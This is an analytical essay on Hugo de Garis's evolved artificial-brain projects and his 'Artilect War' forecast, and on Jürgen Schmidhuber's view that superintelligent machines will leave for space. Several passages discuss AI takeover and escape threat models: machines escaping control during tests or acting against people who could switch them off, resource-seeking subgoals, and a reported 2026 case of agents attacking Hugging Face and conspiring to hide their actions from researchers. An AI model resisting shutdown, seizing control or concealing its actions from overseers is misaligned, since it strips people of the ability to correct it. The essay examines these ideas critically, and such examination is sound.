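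Four of the machines existed worldwide, and de Garis had seen his running for about a month. He wrote that it did evolve modules in a few seconds. He thought the artificial brain itself "could have happened in 2001/2002" but would now have to wait for a second generation of hardware.

### The China-Brain Project

De Garis made his second attempt in Xiamen. Early in 2008 he described a four-year project to build a brain of 15,000 evolved modules. After the first six months, de Garis, Zhou and colleagues reported in *The China-Brain Project* that by October the plan had grown to between 10,000 and 50,000 modules, a staff of about 20 and a budget of 10.5 million yuan. Goertzel helped lead the team's work on language.

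The modules were now ordinary neural networks in software, without cellular automata. To recognise a face, a module took in a colour picture of 60 × 60 pixels, or 10,800 numbers. If every neuron had connected to every other, the network would have had more than 100 million connections, so evolution also had to choose which connections to keep. The group photographed six people from five angles each. A module evolved on three pictures of one person and pictures of two others also recognised the first person in the pictures it had not seen. A shoe detector rejected faces about 95 per cent of the time.

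The brain was to control a small walking robot from the French company Aldebaran. De Garis had used evolution to produce walking in his doctoral work, but here the group decided to use the manufacturer's software for the robot's movements. If the group could evolve a detector in about a second, a robot that met an object none of its detectors recognised could evolve a new one on the spot and add it to its own brain. In that respect, the plan came closer to the machines he had warned about.

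In October 2008 that was still a plan. The group had working single detectors and had shown that one computer could update tens of thousands of dummy modules fast enough for a robot. It was about to write the software to connect real modules, and the first "micro-brain" was to have about a dozen of them. De Garis retired in late 2010, a year before the project was due to finish.

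## De Garis's argument that the dispute would end in a world war

While de Garis was building artificial brains, he warned that people would go to war over such machines. He predicted that people who want to build artilects would fight people who want to stop them, perhaps before any advanced artilect exists. He made this argument in his 2001 manuscript, a 2005 book of the same title and the 2008 conference paper.

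### The three camps

De Garis uses the term "species dominance" for the question of whether people or artilects should be the dominant species. He expects this question to split humanity into Cosmists, who want to build artilects; Terrans, who oppose building them; and Cyborgs, who want to become artilects themselves.

De Garis makes the best Cosmist argument in the manuscript with a story about a visitor who comes to Earth 3 billion years ago and alters the DNA of every bacterium so that nothing with more than one cell can ever evolve. The bacteria are better off, since no animal will ever eat them, but there will be no Einstein and no Beethoven. Cosmists think that refusing to build artilects would cause the same kind of loss, and that people can no more imagine what would be lost than a mouse can study relativity. They also hope that building something godlike will satisfy a religious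 need without contradicting science.

The story is a good reply to anyone who thinks that only the interests of the existing species count. But it doesn't show that artilects would create anything of value, or how much risk to living people their creations would justify. De Garis's Cosmists value one artilect at a trillion trillion human beings. The figure matches his estimate of how much faster a handheld artilect would compute than a brain, which is an odd measure of worth.

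The Terrans argue from self-defence. They say a jury would forgive someone who shot a burglar to save their family, and that they would be protecting the whole species. Nobody can calculate the chance that artilects will turn on people, because evolved machines are too complex to predict, so the only way to make the risk zero is never to build them. Testing them first doesn't help if a machine can escape control during the test. The Terrans' strongest point is that the Cosmists would be gambling with the lives of billions of people who haven't consented. Moving the work to a distant planet doesn't solve this, because the artilects could come back.

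The Cyborgs want to be artilects rather than watch them. Some of them argue that the quarrel will disappear if everybody upgrades. De Garis calls this naive, because it works only if everyone upgrades at the same rate. He pictures a mother who has artilect material no bigger than a grain of sugar put into her baby's brain. About a trillionth of the child's thinking would still be human, so a Terran would think she had killed her baby. Cyborgs who look like everyone else would also make the Terrans more suspicious.

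De Garis considers himself a Cosmist. He avoided taking a side for about ten years, until friends called him a hypocrite for asking humanity to choose when he wouldn't. He admits he chose the camps' names to favour his own side. But he also describes himself as Terran in public, because he thinks people should have the chance to stop the Cosmists, including him. He gives no clear answer when he asks himself whether he would go on if he knew billions would die, and says he will have to live with the dilemma.

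### From a moratorium to a war

De Garis's essay of May 1989 already described a bitter conflict between Cosmists and "Terras" that might become military. But it gave no death toll, and it discussed several possible solutions. De Garis thought the problem strongly justified setting up a skeleton world government within a generation. He considered a ban or moratorium, and asked whether it should last forever. He also suggested sending the Cosmists to another planet to build their artilects and suffer the consequences, though he recognized that some Terrans would find even that too risky.

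In the later versions, each of these ways out becomes a step towards war. In the 2001 manuscript, the United Nations tries to ban machines above a safe level of intelligence after a disaster, such as a household robot poisoning its owners. Countries that depend on the industry, perhaps including Japan, resist the ban and may face an embargo. Eventually every government adopts it, and the Cosmists start operating in secret. A few hundred of them set up a colony on an asteroid, disguised as a mining company or a religious order, and arm it with a weapon such as an artificial plague. The Terrans discover the colony, each side threatens to destroy the other, and war follows.

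In the 2008 paper's scenario, which does not involve an asteroid, there is probably a world government by the middle of the century, and the Terrans seize it in a coup. They begin killing Cosmists and Cyborgs everywhere, but the Cosmists have expected this and have their own army.

De Garis labels the asteroid story as speculation and says the details don't matter much, since many routes lead to the same war. This makes the forecast sound more certain than it is. If a route has six steps and each has a 70 per cent chance of following from the last, the whole route has about a 12 per cent chance of happening. Several routes raise the total, but not by much if they all depend on the same early steps.

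### From smarter products to sabotage

The early steps of de Garis's argument are the most believable. He predicted that each new generation of household robots would talk better than the last, so owners would keep replacing them and the industry would become the largest in the world. Owners would then notice the machines catching up with them and ask how far this would go. De Garis expected people to learn this from robots that clean and babysit, but most have learned it from chatbots.

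De Garis writes that people get used to things and will put up with clever machines as long as nobody gets hurt, so he doesn't expect alarm to rise steadily. In his account, it takes an accident, or a series of them, to turn the public against the industry.

The war also depends on what de Garis calls the "climbing time", the years between the first signs of real intelligence in machines and its explosive growth. If it is under about five years, Cosmists and Terrans won't have time to organise, so there will be no war between them. Ten years might be enough. He expected decades, because he thought AI would have to wait for neuroscience. If the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic continues, the climbing time could be much shorter. Rapid progress therefore makes his war less likely, though it doesn't reduce the danger from the machines themselves.

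In the next step of the argument, political parties form around the three camps. This step is weaker, because existing parties usually take up a new issue, and a party that is divided over the issue is less able to become an army.

In de Garis's scenario, arson at robot factories and the assassination of company heads come next. A handful of people could carry out these attacks even if nearly everyone else opposed them. But it is much harder for sabotage to escalate into war. English textile workers smashed machines between 1811 and 1816, and the government responded with soldiers and hangings, but there was no civil war. De Garis's argument for a war requires two sides with comparable weapons and a reason for one of them to attack.

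### Why the Terrans might strike first

De Garis expects a war because delay favors the Cosmists. The Terrans can defeat other people but not artilects, so if they are going to fight, they have to do it before artilects exist. He adds that the Cosmists can follow this reasoning too and will arm themselves in advance.

Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Two sides may both prefer a deal to a war, yet fight because the side that is growing stronger can't bind itself to keep the deal later. Suppose, for illustration, that control of the future is worth 100 points and that each side would lose 10 points in a war, whoever won. Suppose also that the Terrans would have an 80 per cent chance of winning today, but only 10 per cent once the Cosmists have artilects.

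| Outcome | Terrans' expected points | Cosmists' expected points |
|---|---|---|
| War today | 80 − 10 = 70 | 20 − 10 = 10 |
| A deal that both sides keep | 75 | 25 |
| War after the Cosmists have artilects | 10 − 10 = 0 | 90 − 10 = 80 |

Both sides would do better under the deal than in a war today. But once the Cosmists have artilects, they can expect 80 points from a war and only 25 from the deal, so they will insist on at least 80, leaving the Terrans with 20 at most. If the Terrans foresee this, they will attack now, because they can expect 70 points from fighting now.

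The Terrans can't commit themselves to a deal either. Suppose the Cosmists hand over their laboratories and weapons as a sign of good faith, and this raises the Terrans' chance of winning to 95 per cent. A war would then leave the Cosmists with 5 − 10 = −5 points, so the Terrans could demand everything instead of giving them the 25 points they had promised.

Cosmist preparations can make a Terran attack more or less likely. If new weapons cut the Terrans' chance of winning today to 50 per cent, an attack is worth 40 points, still better than 20. If they cut it below 30 per cent, attacking is no longer the better choice. The preparations may therefore prevent the war once they are complete, but they give the Terrans a reason to attack before then.

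This is the strongest part of de Garis's argument because it explains how a war could start even if nobody wanted one. But it is harder to reconcile with the death toll he predicts. His Terrans plan to kill a few million Cosmists to save billions of people. If killing 5 million people were certain to remove the threat to a population of 9 billion, it would save lives on average if the chance of extinction were above 1 in 1,800. If the attack instead starts a war that kills 3 billion, the threshold rises to 1 in 3. If the Terrans also have only an even chance of winning, which is roughly what de Garis gave them in 2001, it rises to 1 in 2.

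Terrans who count everyone who might live in the future would accept a war at much lower odds. So would Terrans who wrongly expected a quick victory, a mistake that has often started wars. But leaders who believed de Garis's forecast would have a strong reason to look for an alternative to attacking.

### What could break the chain

One alternative is a limit on building artilects that each side can check. In the example, the Terrans attack because they expect their chance of winning to fall from 80 to 10 per cent. If inspectors could show that nobody was building an artilect, the Terrans could safely wait without having to trust the Cosmists.

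De Garis doubts that anyone could enforce such a limit. He thinks people might use molecular technology to build artilects in their basements, and that governments would have to become police states to stop them. In 2012 he still expected politicians to outlaw artilects, and used this as an argument against funding the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called. 33rd Square's *Hugo De Garis Falls Out With The Transhumanists* (2012) calls this his weakest argument and compares it to predicting that nobody will ever clone a human because the law forbids it. The objection is fair, but even a temporary ban can prevent a war if it makes cheating slow or visible enough for the other side to respond without attacking first.

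How easily inspectors could detect cheating depends on the technology. Training the largest models now takes tens of thousands of specialised chips in buildings that use as much electricity as a town, and inspectors could find those far more easily than a project in a basement. Detection gets harder as better methods reduce the computing power needed, and a finished model is a file that somebody can copy.

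Opinion may also be too mixed for two armies to form. De Garis writes that he paints the camps in black and white "for dramatic effect", and that most people probably have some of each in them. People who feel torn are unlikely to join a global purge. They can also change their minds, as de Garis mentions when he says that Cosmists who see real Cyborgs might become Terrans.

De Garis replies that persuasion will never reach everybody, and that a few hundred determined Cosmists would be enough to build artilects. But a few hundred people would be a matter for the police unless they had a weapon that could kill billions. In the manuscript they have one, while in the 2008 paper the Cosmists have an army instead. So the war requires either a very large Cosmist camp or a very small one with such a weapon, and evidence for one doesn't support the other.

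De Garis also lists eight ways in which humanity might escape catastrophe. He calls none of them very probable, but some of his comments are more hopeful. In one, people get used to artilects and the artilects then leave the planet, which he calls "definitely a plausible scenario". In another, the Cosmists escape into space and their artilects leave the solar system. He writes that this might be the one that really happens. These comments are hard to reconcile with his introduction, where he calls a major war "almost certain".

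### Testing the death toll

De Garis calls a war that kills billions a "gigadeath" war. He gets the figure by extending a graph of deaths in major wars. The graph in the 2008 paper has three points from the past: 1 million deaths in the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million in the First World War and 50 to 100 million in the Second.

The graph has no formula, but it is natural to read it as showing a constant rate of growth. If deaths rose from 1 million in 1815 to 75 million in 1945, they grew by about 3.4 per cent a year. At that rate, a major war in 2080 would kill 6.6 billion people. This forecast depends heavily on the figure for the Second World War. With 50 million deaths it is 2.9 billion, and with 100 million it is 11.9 billion, which is more people than the United Nations expects to be alive then.

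The graph's starting point is also too low. Historians usually estimate that the Napoleonic Wars killed between about 3.5 and 6 million people, including civilians. The graph leaves out the Taiping Rebellion, a civil war in China from 1850 to 1864 that killed at least 20 million people by most estimates. With that war included, deaths reach the level of the First World War half a century earlier, and the curve is much flatter.

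Five million deaths were a larger share of humanity in 1815 than they would be now, so the last column of the table assumes that the share of people killed, rather than the number, grows at a constant rate. It uses world populations of 1 billion in 1815, 1.3 billion in 1864, 2.3 billion in 1945 and 10.3 billion in 2080.

| Starting point | Deaths in 2080 if the number grows steadily | Deaths in 2080 if the share grows steadily |
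|---|---|---|
| Napoleonic Wars, 1 million (de Garis) | 6.6 billion | 122% of humanity |
| Napoleonic Wars, 5 million | 1.2 billion | 23%, or 2.4 billion |
| Taiping Rebellion, 20 million | 680 million | 11%, or 1.2 billion |

All three rows end with 75 million deaths in 1945. Using more accurate history cuts the forecast by more than four fifths, but adjusting for population raises it again because the population grows so much after 1945. With that adjustment, de Garis's own figures give a death toll larger than the number of people alive, which is impossible. The method can produce almost any number from a few hundred million upwards, depending on which wars one includes and how one counts them.

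It also fails for the years since 1945. On de Garis's curve, a major war in 2026 would kill about 1.1 billion people. The deadliest wars since 1945 have killed a few million each, far fewer than the Second World War, and adding them to the graph would make the line fall. De Garis could answer that they weren't major wars in his sense, but then the graph shows only the death tolls of wars chosen for being very deadly.

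De Garis could still be right that the war would kill billions. A full-scale nuclear war could plausibly kill that many people, mostly through famine, and later weapons may be worse. This argument depends on what weapons can do, not on the graph. Neither argument shows how likely the war is.

### What the audience votes show

At the end of his talks, de Garis asked the audience whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk that they would decide to wipe people out. In 2001 he wrote that he had expected about 10 per cent to say yes. Instead the votes were around 50/50, 60/40 or 40/60, and he concluded that an even split would make the war more bitter.

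The votes are real evidence that many people who understand the risk as he describes it are still drawn to the idea, but they are poor evidence of what humanity as a whole thinks. People who go to a talk on artificial brains are probably more interested in technology than most, and they voted after an hour or so with a speaker who calls himself a Cosmist at heart. He doesn't report how many people voted, or where. A random sample of 100 people from an evenly divided population would normally split somewhere between 40/60 and 60/40. A larger sample would narrow that range, but it would not correct for who chose to come.

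A show of hands also doesn't measure how strongly people feel. De Garis says that most people in the audiences, like him, were "highly ambivalent". Britain split 52 to 48 over leaving the European Union, and the bitter dispute didn't lead to war. The number of people on each side who would kill for their view matters more to whether a war starts, and nobody asked the audiences about that.

De Garis didn't fully trust the votes either. In the manuscript he predicts that most people will side with the Terrans when the choice is real, because fear is stronger than abstract argument. If he is right, the even split that makes him so gloomy will have disappeared before the war starts.

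### The critics

Many early critics attacked the idea that machines would take over. Malcolm (2000), in *Why robots won't rule the world*, calls such ideas "silly" and is surprised that so many educated people take them seriously. Whitby (2000), in *The supposed inevitability of robot domination*, objects that forecasters like de Garis treat a possible outcome as inevitable. Whitby argues that the cleverest people don't rule human societies, so the cleverest machines might not either. Machines would also need a motive to dominate people, and gaining power would take them much effort.

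These are good objections to a robot takeover, but they only partly apply to de Garis's war. His Terrans attack because they fear what artilects might do, and people have fought over dangers that turned out not to exist. Whitby recognises that in de Garis's version the motives are those of people who favour the robots. The objection about inevitability does apply, since de Garis writes of a "cosmic inevitability" in the rise of the artilect and gives no probabilities for the steps leading to it.

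Kevin Warwick, a British professor of cybernetics who had electronics implanted in his own arm, was closer to an ally of de Garis than a critic. His former colleague J. Mark Bishop recalls that Warwick predicted in 1997 that machines would overtake people. Warwick's answer was for people to join the machines. According to Scientific American, he argued in the 2003 documentary *Building Gods* that people without implants would be at a serious disadvantage because they couldn't communicate with superintelligent machines. This is the Cyborg position, and it supports de Garis's worry, because people who refuse implants have more to fear if those who accept them gain a large advantage.

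Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who expects people to merge with their machines, took the optimistic side against de Garis in a BBC *Horizon* programme in October 2006. In the BBC's preview, de Garis warns that artilects may treat people "like mosquitoes". Kurzweil's hope is much the same as the Cyborgs', and de Garis gives both much the same reply, that not everybody will merge, or at the same speed. Neither man questioned whether such machines were coming. The Register's review, *With Horizon, the BBC abandons science*, complained that for balance the BBC had cast someone who shared the programme's premise and merely thought the result was bad. This criticism of the debate is fair, but it doesn't show that the premise is wrong.

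Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, reads *The Artilect War* as a religious apocalypse in his book *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). De Garis invites this reading by calling Cosmism a scientist's religion, describing artilects as gods, and predicting a final war before they arrive. A forecast that resembles a religious story can still come true, and people with religious convictions have fought many wars. But Geraci's reading may help explain why de Garis treats compromise as hopeless, since people can bargain over a new industry much more easily than over the creation of gods.

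### The forecast and the politics of 2026

De Garis expected the war in the second half of this century, so nothing that has happened by 2026 can refute his prediction. So far, readers can check only whether the early steps match his description.

The public alarm now shows in polls. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64 per cent of American adults said AI was developing too fast and only 8 per cent said too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) cites a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73 per cent of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

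These answers are closer to de Garis's hunch about a Terran majority than to his audience votes, but the polls asked different questions from his. Someone can think AI is moving too fast and still want it to continue more slowly. The AP-NORC majority also included most Democrats and most Republicans, so the issue hasn't produced the opposed parties he predicted. Opinion differs more between regions. Ipsos's *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI and those in Europe and North America more nervous.

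Crowds have already destroyed some intelligent machines, but these attacks are weak evidence for the sabotage that de Garis predicted. In February 2024 people in San Francisco's Chinatown set fire to an empty driverless taxi, and in June 2025 protesters in Los Angeles burned several more during demonstrations against immigration raids. Neither crowd seems to have been protesting against machines becoming too intelligent.

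He was right that the United States and China would be the main rivals, and that each would fear falling behind in military AI. He thought this rivalry would make a limit impossible for decades. But Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported in September that the two governments had agreed on regular talks and a channel for AI incidents. In November, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), President Trump said that he and President Xi had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", and China said in its account that AI should always stay under human control. Trump gave no details. A channel for incidents can keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack, but it doesn't let either country check what the other is building.

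## What Schmidhuber expects machines smarter than people to do

Schmidhuber agrees with de Garis that machines will become far more intelligent than people and that people won't be able to control them for long. But he doesn't expect a great war. He thinks the machines will set their own goals and move into space, where nearly all the energy and raw material is, and will take little interest in the people they leave behind.

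### A date taken from history

In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, which he wrote in 2006, Schmidhuber argues that the gaps between great breakthroughs keep halving. He starts with computing. Wilhelm Schickard built a mechanical calculator in 1623, and Charles Babbage conceived a program-controlled computer about two centuries later. About a century after that, Gödel and others founded theoretical computer science, and Konrad Zuse built the first working program-controlled computers. The World Wide Web followed half a century later, in 1990. If the next gap lasts 25 years and the halving continues, all the gaps after 1990 add up to

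25 + 12.5 + 6.25 + … = 50 years

The series therefore ends in 2040. Schmidhuber calls its end the Omega point and expects it between 2030 and 2040. The last revolutions in such a series would be seconds apart, so the series makes sense only as a claim that change will become extremely fast around then.

He finds the same pattern in the whole of human history, counting back from 2040 in lifetimes of 80 years. These are some of his entries:

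| Lifetimes before 2040 | Approximate date | Milestone |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 38,900 BC | Modern humans spread from Africa |
| 128 | 8200 BC | Agriculture and permanent settlements |
| 64 | 3100 BC | Writing |
| 16 | AD 760 | Printing in China |
| 4 | 1720 | Steam engines and the start of the Industrial Revolution |
| 1 | 1960 | Commercial computers and spacecraft |
| 1/2 | 2000 | Personal computers and the Web |
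| 1/4 | 2020 | Left open |

Schmidhuber allows each date an error of a little over 10 per cent of its distance from 2040, so it is easy to find an event that matches. On a logarithmic scale, where each halving of that distance has the same length, a window of 10 per cent either way covers about 29 per cent of the interval between consecutive dates. If each interval contains ten randomly scattered events that a historian might call important, the chance that at least one falls in the window is 97 per cent.

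He raises two doubts about this forecast. He would like to live to see the Omega point, so he may be picking the events that fit. History books may also give equal space to periods that each last twice as long as the next, which would make important events seem to speed up towards the present in any age. A historian in 1525 could have pointed to European printing in about 1444, the rediscovery of America 48 years later and the Reformation 24 years after that. The same calculation would have put the Omega point in 1540. Schmidhuber (2012), an update of the paper, repeats the forecast and the second doubt.

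Given these doubts, the list is hardly evidence for 2040. Its one open prediction doesn't support that date either. The paper's introduction expects the next breakthrough by 2015, the list puts it in 2020, and neither specifies what it will be. METR's finding that Anthropic's models have been improving faster is much better evidence that change is speeding up, though it covers only a few years.

Schmidhuber's forecast for hardware has become more modest. In 2006 he expected computers to become about 1,000 times faster every decade, and a single machine to approach the raw power of all human brains combined by the time of the Omega point. In *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence*, Schmidhuber (2024) says that computing gets ten times cheaper every five years, or 100 times per decade. Over the 34 years from 2006 to 2040, the slower rate would leave a machine about 2,500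 times less powerful, matching about 3 million brains instead of 8 billion. This is close to his guess in a 2015 Reddit question session, excerpted in FastML's *Juergen Schmidhuber's answers from the Reddit AMA*, that a large computer might have the brain power of a city in 2035.

He gives wider ranges for when machines will overtake people. In TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017), a report of his talk at the AI for Good Global Summit that June, he expects machines to match human intelligence "within the next few decades" and to exceed it very soon afterwards. That December, the forecast in The Hindu's *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017) was two decades, or about 2037. When a Reddit user asked about the next 20 years, he said he had no idea what would happen to society. He compared a person predicting the future of humankind to a neuron predicting what its brain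 will do.

### Why he expects them to leave

Schmidhuber has been much more definite about where the machines will go, and his reasoning starts with how they learn. He thinks machines that only imitate people will never become as intelligent as machines that choose their own experiments, as babies do.

Schmidhuber formally defines curiosity as a reward for learning progress, which a machine receives whenever its model of the world gets better at predicting or compressing what it has observed. Suppose a robot needs 10,000 bits to store its record of a swinging pendulum, but only 4,000 once it has learned the rhythm. It gets 6,000 points, one for each bit saved. Another hour of watching might save only 50 more bits, so the robot looks for something else to learn.

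A curious system gets no reward for random static on a screen, because no model can compress it. This rule improves on the system Schmidhuber describes from 1990, in which one network was meant to produce outputs whose consequences another network would fail to predict. That system would keep returning to static, because static never becomes predictable. Schmidhuber says his laboratory has had curious systems for decades, and his 2026 note on recursive self-improvement includes work that combines self-improvement with curiosity.

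Schmidhuber argues that machines that want to learn more will go to space for the energy and materials to build more computers and run more experiments. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, and its oxygen makes many robots rust. The asteroid belt has plenty of material for factories that build copies of themselves. Once there are receivers elsewhere, robot minds can travel between them by radio at the speed of light.

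At the 2017 summit, Schmidhuber said that machines would begin spreading this century and cover the galaxy within a few hundred thousand years. But spacecraft, which are slower than radio, would first have to deliver the receivers. The far edge of the Milky Way is about 75,000 light years away, so the spacecraft would have to average a quarter of the speed of light to reach it in 300,000 years.

His other reason for optimism is that beings are mostly interested in those like themselves, because those are the ones they can compete or collaborate with. He says politicians are interested in other politicians and goats in other goats, and he adds frogs and reporters in *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a BCG interview. He therefore expects very intelligent machines to be interested mainly in each other. He told Reddit users that people are much more intelligent than ants but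 don't exterminate them, "except for the few that invade our homes".

### Interest, indifference and resources

Schmidhuber's statements seem to differ on how interested the machines will be in people. The headline in The Hindu says they will be "very interested in us", while on Reddit he said they would mostly be interested in other machines. He combines the two views in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Juergen Schmidhuber*, where he says the machines will at first be fascinated by life and by the civilisation that produced them, but will lose interest once they understand both.

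This follows from his definition of curiosity, but it makes the machines' interest an unreliable protection for people. According to VoiceRank's show notes for a more recent podcast, he argues that fascination will motivate machines to protect life. His definition, however, gives them no reward for doing so. A biologist can be fascinated by mice and still dissect them, and a machine rewarded for learning might learn a great deal from experiments that harm people. It would have a reason to keep people around only while they could still teach it something.

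After that, people would depend on the machines' indifference, which would give them little protection. Builders have nothing against ants, but they destroy nests that are in the way of a road. Ants also can't switch people off. If people could still shut down the machines' computers, the machines would have a reason to act against them, as people do against ants in the house.

Machines indifferent to people would be safer far away, so the danger depends heavily on how soon they leave Earth. In the 2024 talk, Schmidhuber says that no robot can do with a football what a twelve-year-old can, and that everything in the physical world is much harder for AI than work behind a screen. He also thinks that full self-improvement needs better hardware. His account therefore suggests that intelligent software will probably arrive well before factories on asteroids. Until those factories exist, the machines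 will need land, electricity and minerals on Earth, which people need too.

Machines could also grow a lot on Earth before they would have to leave. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts of power, and about 174,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the planet. A machine economy that started with as much power as humanity uses now and doubled it every two years would need all that sunlight after about 26 years, and it could crowd people out long before then.

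The physicist Stephen Hawking made a more general form of this objection in 2015. In Future of Life Institute's *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*, he cites the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who argued that survival and more resources help with almost any goal, so a very intelligent machine will probably seek both. People may then suffer if it takes their resources. Schmidhuber would reply that there is far more to take elsewhere. But machines that collected sunlight all around the Sun would also have to leave a gap for light to reach the Earth. The gap would reduce their energy by less than a billionth, so they would leave it if they cared even slightly about people, but they would have no reason to if they didn't care at all.

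Nor do different goals prevent conflict. A farmer and a dam builder want different things and can still fight over the same valley.

### Hinton's objection

In September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, pointed to another source of conflict. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) describes his example of an AI told to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent AI might conclude that the best way is to get rid of people, while a really smart one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide so that they could live in a better world. But Hinton thinks even a benevolent machine might take control away from people, because that is how to get things done.

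Hinton's machine works out a subgoal, a step towards the goal it already has, and people are in the way. It doesn't have to be interested in people or hostile to them. Schmidhuber could answer that people gave Hinton's machines their goals, while he expects the most intelligent machines to choose their own. The problem remains, because a machine that chooses to learn as much as possible also has subgoals, such as getting more computers and keeping them switched on.

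In the 2024 talk, Schmidhuber describes his own work on carbon dioxide, which uses a neural network that learns from chemical experiments and suggests catalysts for removing the gas from the air. The network only proposes experiments and learns from the results, so it has no need to get anyone out of its way. Hinton worries about agents that can act on their own plans. He points to agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 after being told to work out how to exploit a software flaw. He says they worked together and conspired to hide their actions from the researchers. These agents weren't driven by curiosity in Schmidhuber's sense, so the attack doesn't test his forecast, but it shows that a harmful subgoal can arise without ill will towards people.

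### People as the nearer danger

In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, a 2011 email interview, Schmidhuber quotes one of his own papers, which says that attempts to allow only provably friendly AI "seem doomed". He expects that once somebody publishes a practical Gödel machine that accepts any utility function, many users will give it goals that conflict with other people's. Physics and the supply of resources will then determine which machines multiply, and the survivors will decide in hindsight which values were good.

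This passage is hard to reconcile with his optimism. A Gödel machine may protect its own goal, but competition among many machines favours those whose goals make them best at gathering resources, and nothing ensures that those goals leave room for people. When a Reddit user quoted the passage in 2015 and asked whether he still believed it, Schmidhuber referred the user to his "optimistic answer" about ants and asteroids. The user had also asked whether it would be better not to publish such a recipe, and Schmidhuber asked in return whether it would be better if a single person had it. His worry about secrecy is fair, but a group that outsiders can inspect could keep the recipe instead.

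In the same 2011 interview, he put the probability that badly made AI would wipe people out at "low for the next few months", which is either a joke or a refusal to answer. He thought that within a few decades an AI would probably go from human level or below to massively superhuman intelligence in hours or days. One reader objected that the first such machine could then take over before it had any competitors. Another replied that the world is a big place and that a machine without physical means might get stuck. Schmidhuber's later emphasis on hardware supports the second reader's point, because nobody can build a chip factory in a few days.

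Schmidhuber thinks the biggest threat to people will, as always, come from other people, because people have similar goals and so want the same things. In May 2023 he told the Guardian that nobody could stop AI research, since countries with different goals wouldn't all join a moratorium, and that nuclear bombs worried him more than AI did. He also expects defenders to use the same tools as attackers. Hinton agrees that people with bad intentions are a danger, and gave Vladimir Putin as his example. But the danger from people adds to the danger from machines, because when someone gives a powerful machine a harmful goal, the machine also pursues whatever subgoals come with it.

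### Two attitudes to being succeeded

Schmidhuber has much in common with de Garis's Cosmists. In Deutsche Telekom's *Video-Interview with Prof. Jürgen Schmidhuber, often described as the father of AI*, he says people should be delighted to be part of a process that takes the universe to a higher level of complexity. At the 2017 summit he compared this step to the origin of life and said people would not remain "the crown of creation". Like de Garis's story about the bacteria, the comparison doesn't show that greater complexity is worth what living people might lose.

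De Garis takes that loss more seriously and wants people to have the chance to stop the Cosmists. Schmidhuber calls it a privilege to contribute to the beginnings of the process, which he treats as something that will happen whether or not people agree to it.

De Garis also thinks artilects might leave the planet, but he still expects a war because people would fight before the artilects exist. Schmidhuber's forecast is about what the machines will do once they exist, so it could prevent that war only if the Terrans believed it beforehand.

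In the earlier example of the commitment problem, the Terrans could expect 70 points from attacking at once and at most 20 from waiting. Suppose they valued an Earth that the machines had left in peace at the full 100 points. They would then do better to wait only if they were more than 62.5 per cent sure that the machines would leave. Schmidhuber supports his forecast that they would leave with analogies to goats and ants, but he gives the Terrans no way to check it before somebody builds the machines.

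## How far the two worked apart from Bay Area circles

Schmidhuber and de Garis both built their careers far from the San Francisco Bay Area, where many of the people who worry about self-improving machines now work. One of the earliest groups of such people was the Singularity Institute, which began in 2000 and later became MIRI. The Canadian magazine Maisonneuve (2010) describes the early institute as essentially an email list with a small readership. Most readers were futurists: transhumanists, who want technology to take people beyond their biological limits, or extropians, a branch of the same movement that started in California. A few were researchers interested in artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine as versatile as a person.

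Some people see Schmidhuber and de Garis as proof that ideas about self-improving machines also arose independently in Europe, while others see the two as members of one international network. Which view fits better depends on whether one looks at where they first wrote down their ideas, who funded their work, or who adopted it.

### Where the ideas first appeared

Schmidhuber wrote his thesis in Munich in 1987, and de Garis dated his essay May 1989. The extropians' mailing list started in the early 1990s and the Singularity Institute later, so neither man can have got his ideas from either.

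De Garis cites ten works in the essay, mostly popular books about computers and technical ones about neural networks and chips. In one, *The Enchanted Loom*, the American astronomer Robert Jastrow had already predicted that thinking machines would succeed people as the most intelligent form of life. De Garis therefore had American sources, but they were books anyone in Brussels could buy.

The essay came out in 1990 in the *Revue Internationale de Philosophie*, a Belgian journal, but American researchers had already seen the argument. *What If AI Succeeds?* had appeared in June 1989 in *AI Magazine*, published by the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, which had its office in Menlo Park, in Silicon Valley. It was the first article in the issue (AI Magazine, 1989), and de Garis calls it the cover story. So a Bay Area publisher printed his warning first, although he was living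 in Brussels when he wrote it.

Schmidhuber's thesis also has a Bay Area connection. He credits EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat developed at Stanford and which edited its own rules of thumb. The thesis therefore wasn't purely European, though this influence came from a computer scientist rather than a circle of futurists.

The dates are weaker evidence of independence for the Gödel machine, because the Singularity Institute was already three years old when Schmidhuber posted the first version on 25 September 2003. He posted it as an IDSIA report, giving addresses near Lugano and in Munich. But his citations suggest that he was building on his own earlier research. He wrote or co-wrote 22 of the 63 works cited in the 2006 version, including his 1987 thesis, a 1993 paper on the self-modifying network and the papers on the success-story algorithm. Most of the others are about logic, probability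 or machine learning.

De Garis isn't among the 63, and in his 2008 paper he cites only his own book. The two men seem to have had very little influence on each other.

### Who paid for the work

The Swiss National Science Foundation paid for part of the theory behind the Gödel machine through its grant for Hutter's work at IDSIA. For the Gödel machine itself, Schmidhuber thanks 13 people by name but no funder, so the money probably came from his ordinary posts at IDSIA and the Technical University of Munich.

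De Garis spent about eight years at ATR in Japan, and told Ben Goertzel that he left because the country's "suppression of big egoed individualism" enraged him. Goertzel wrote in his profile *Hugo de Garis* that Starlab in Brussels was paying de Garis's salary but wasn't giving the brain project the support it needed. His grant in China was 3 million yuan over four years, or about $109,000 a year. The whole sum would have bought roughly one CAM-Brain Machine at the $400,000 price that Goertzel quotes.

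The chips in de Garis's machine came from Xilinx, a Silicon Valley company in San Jose. Xilinx stopped making that model, and Goertzel reports that, as a result, only a few more machines of the same design could be built.

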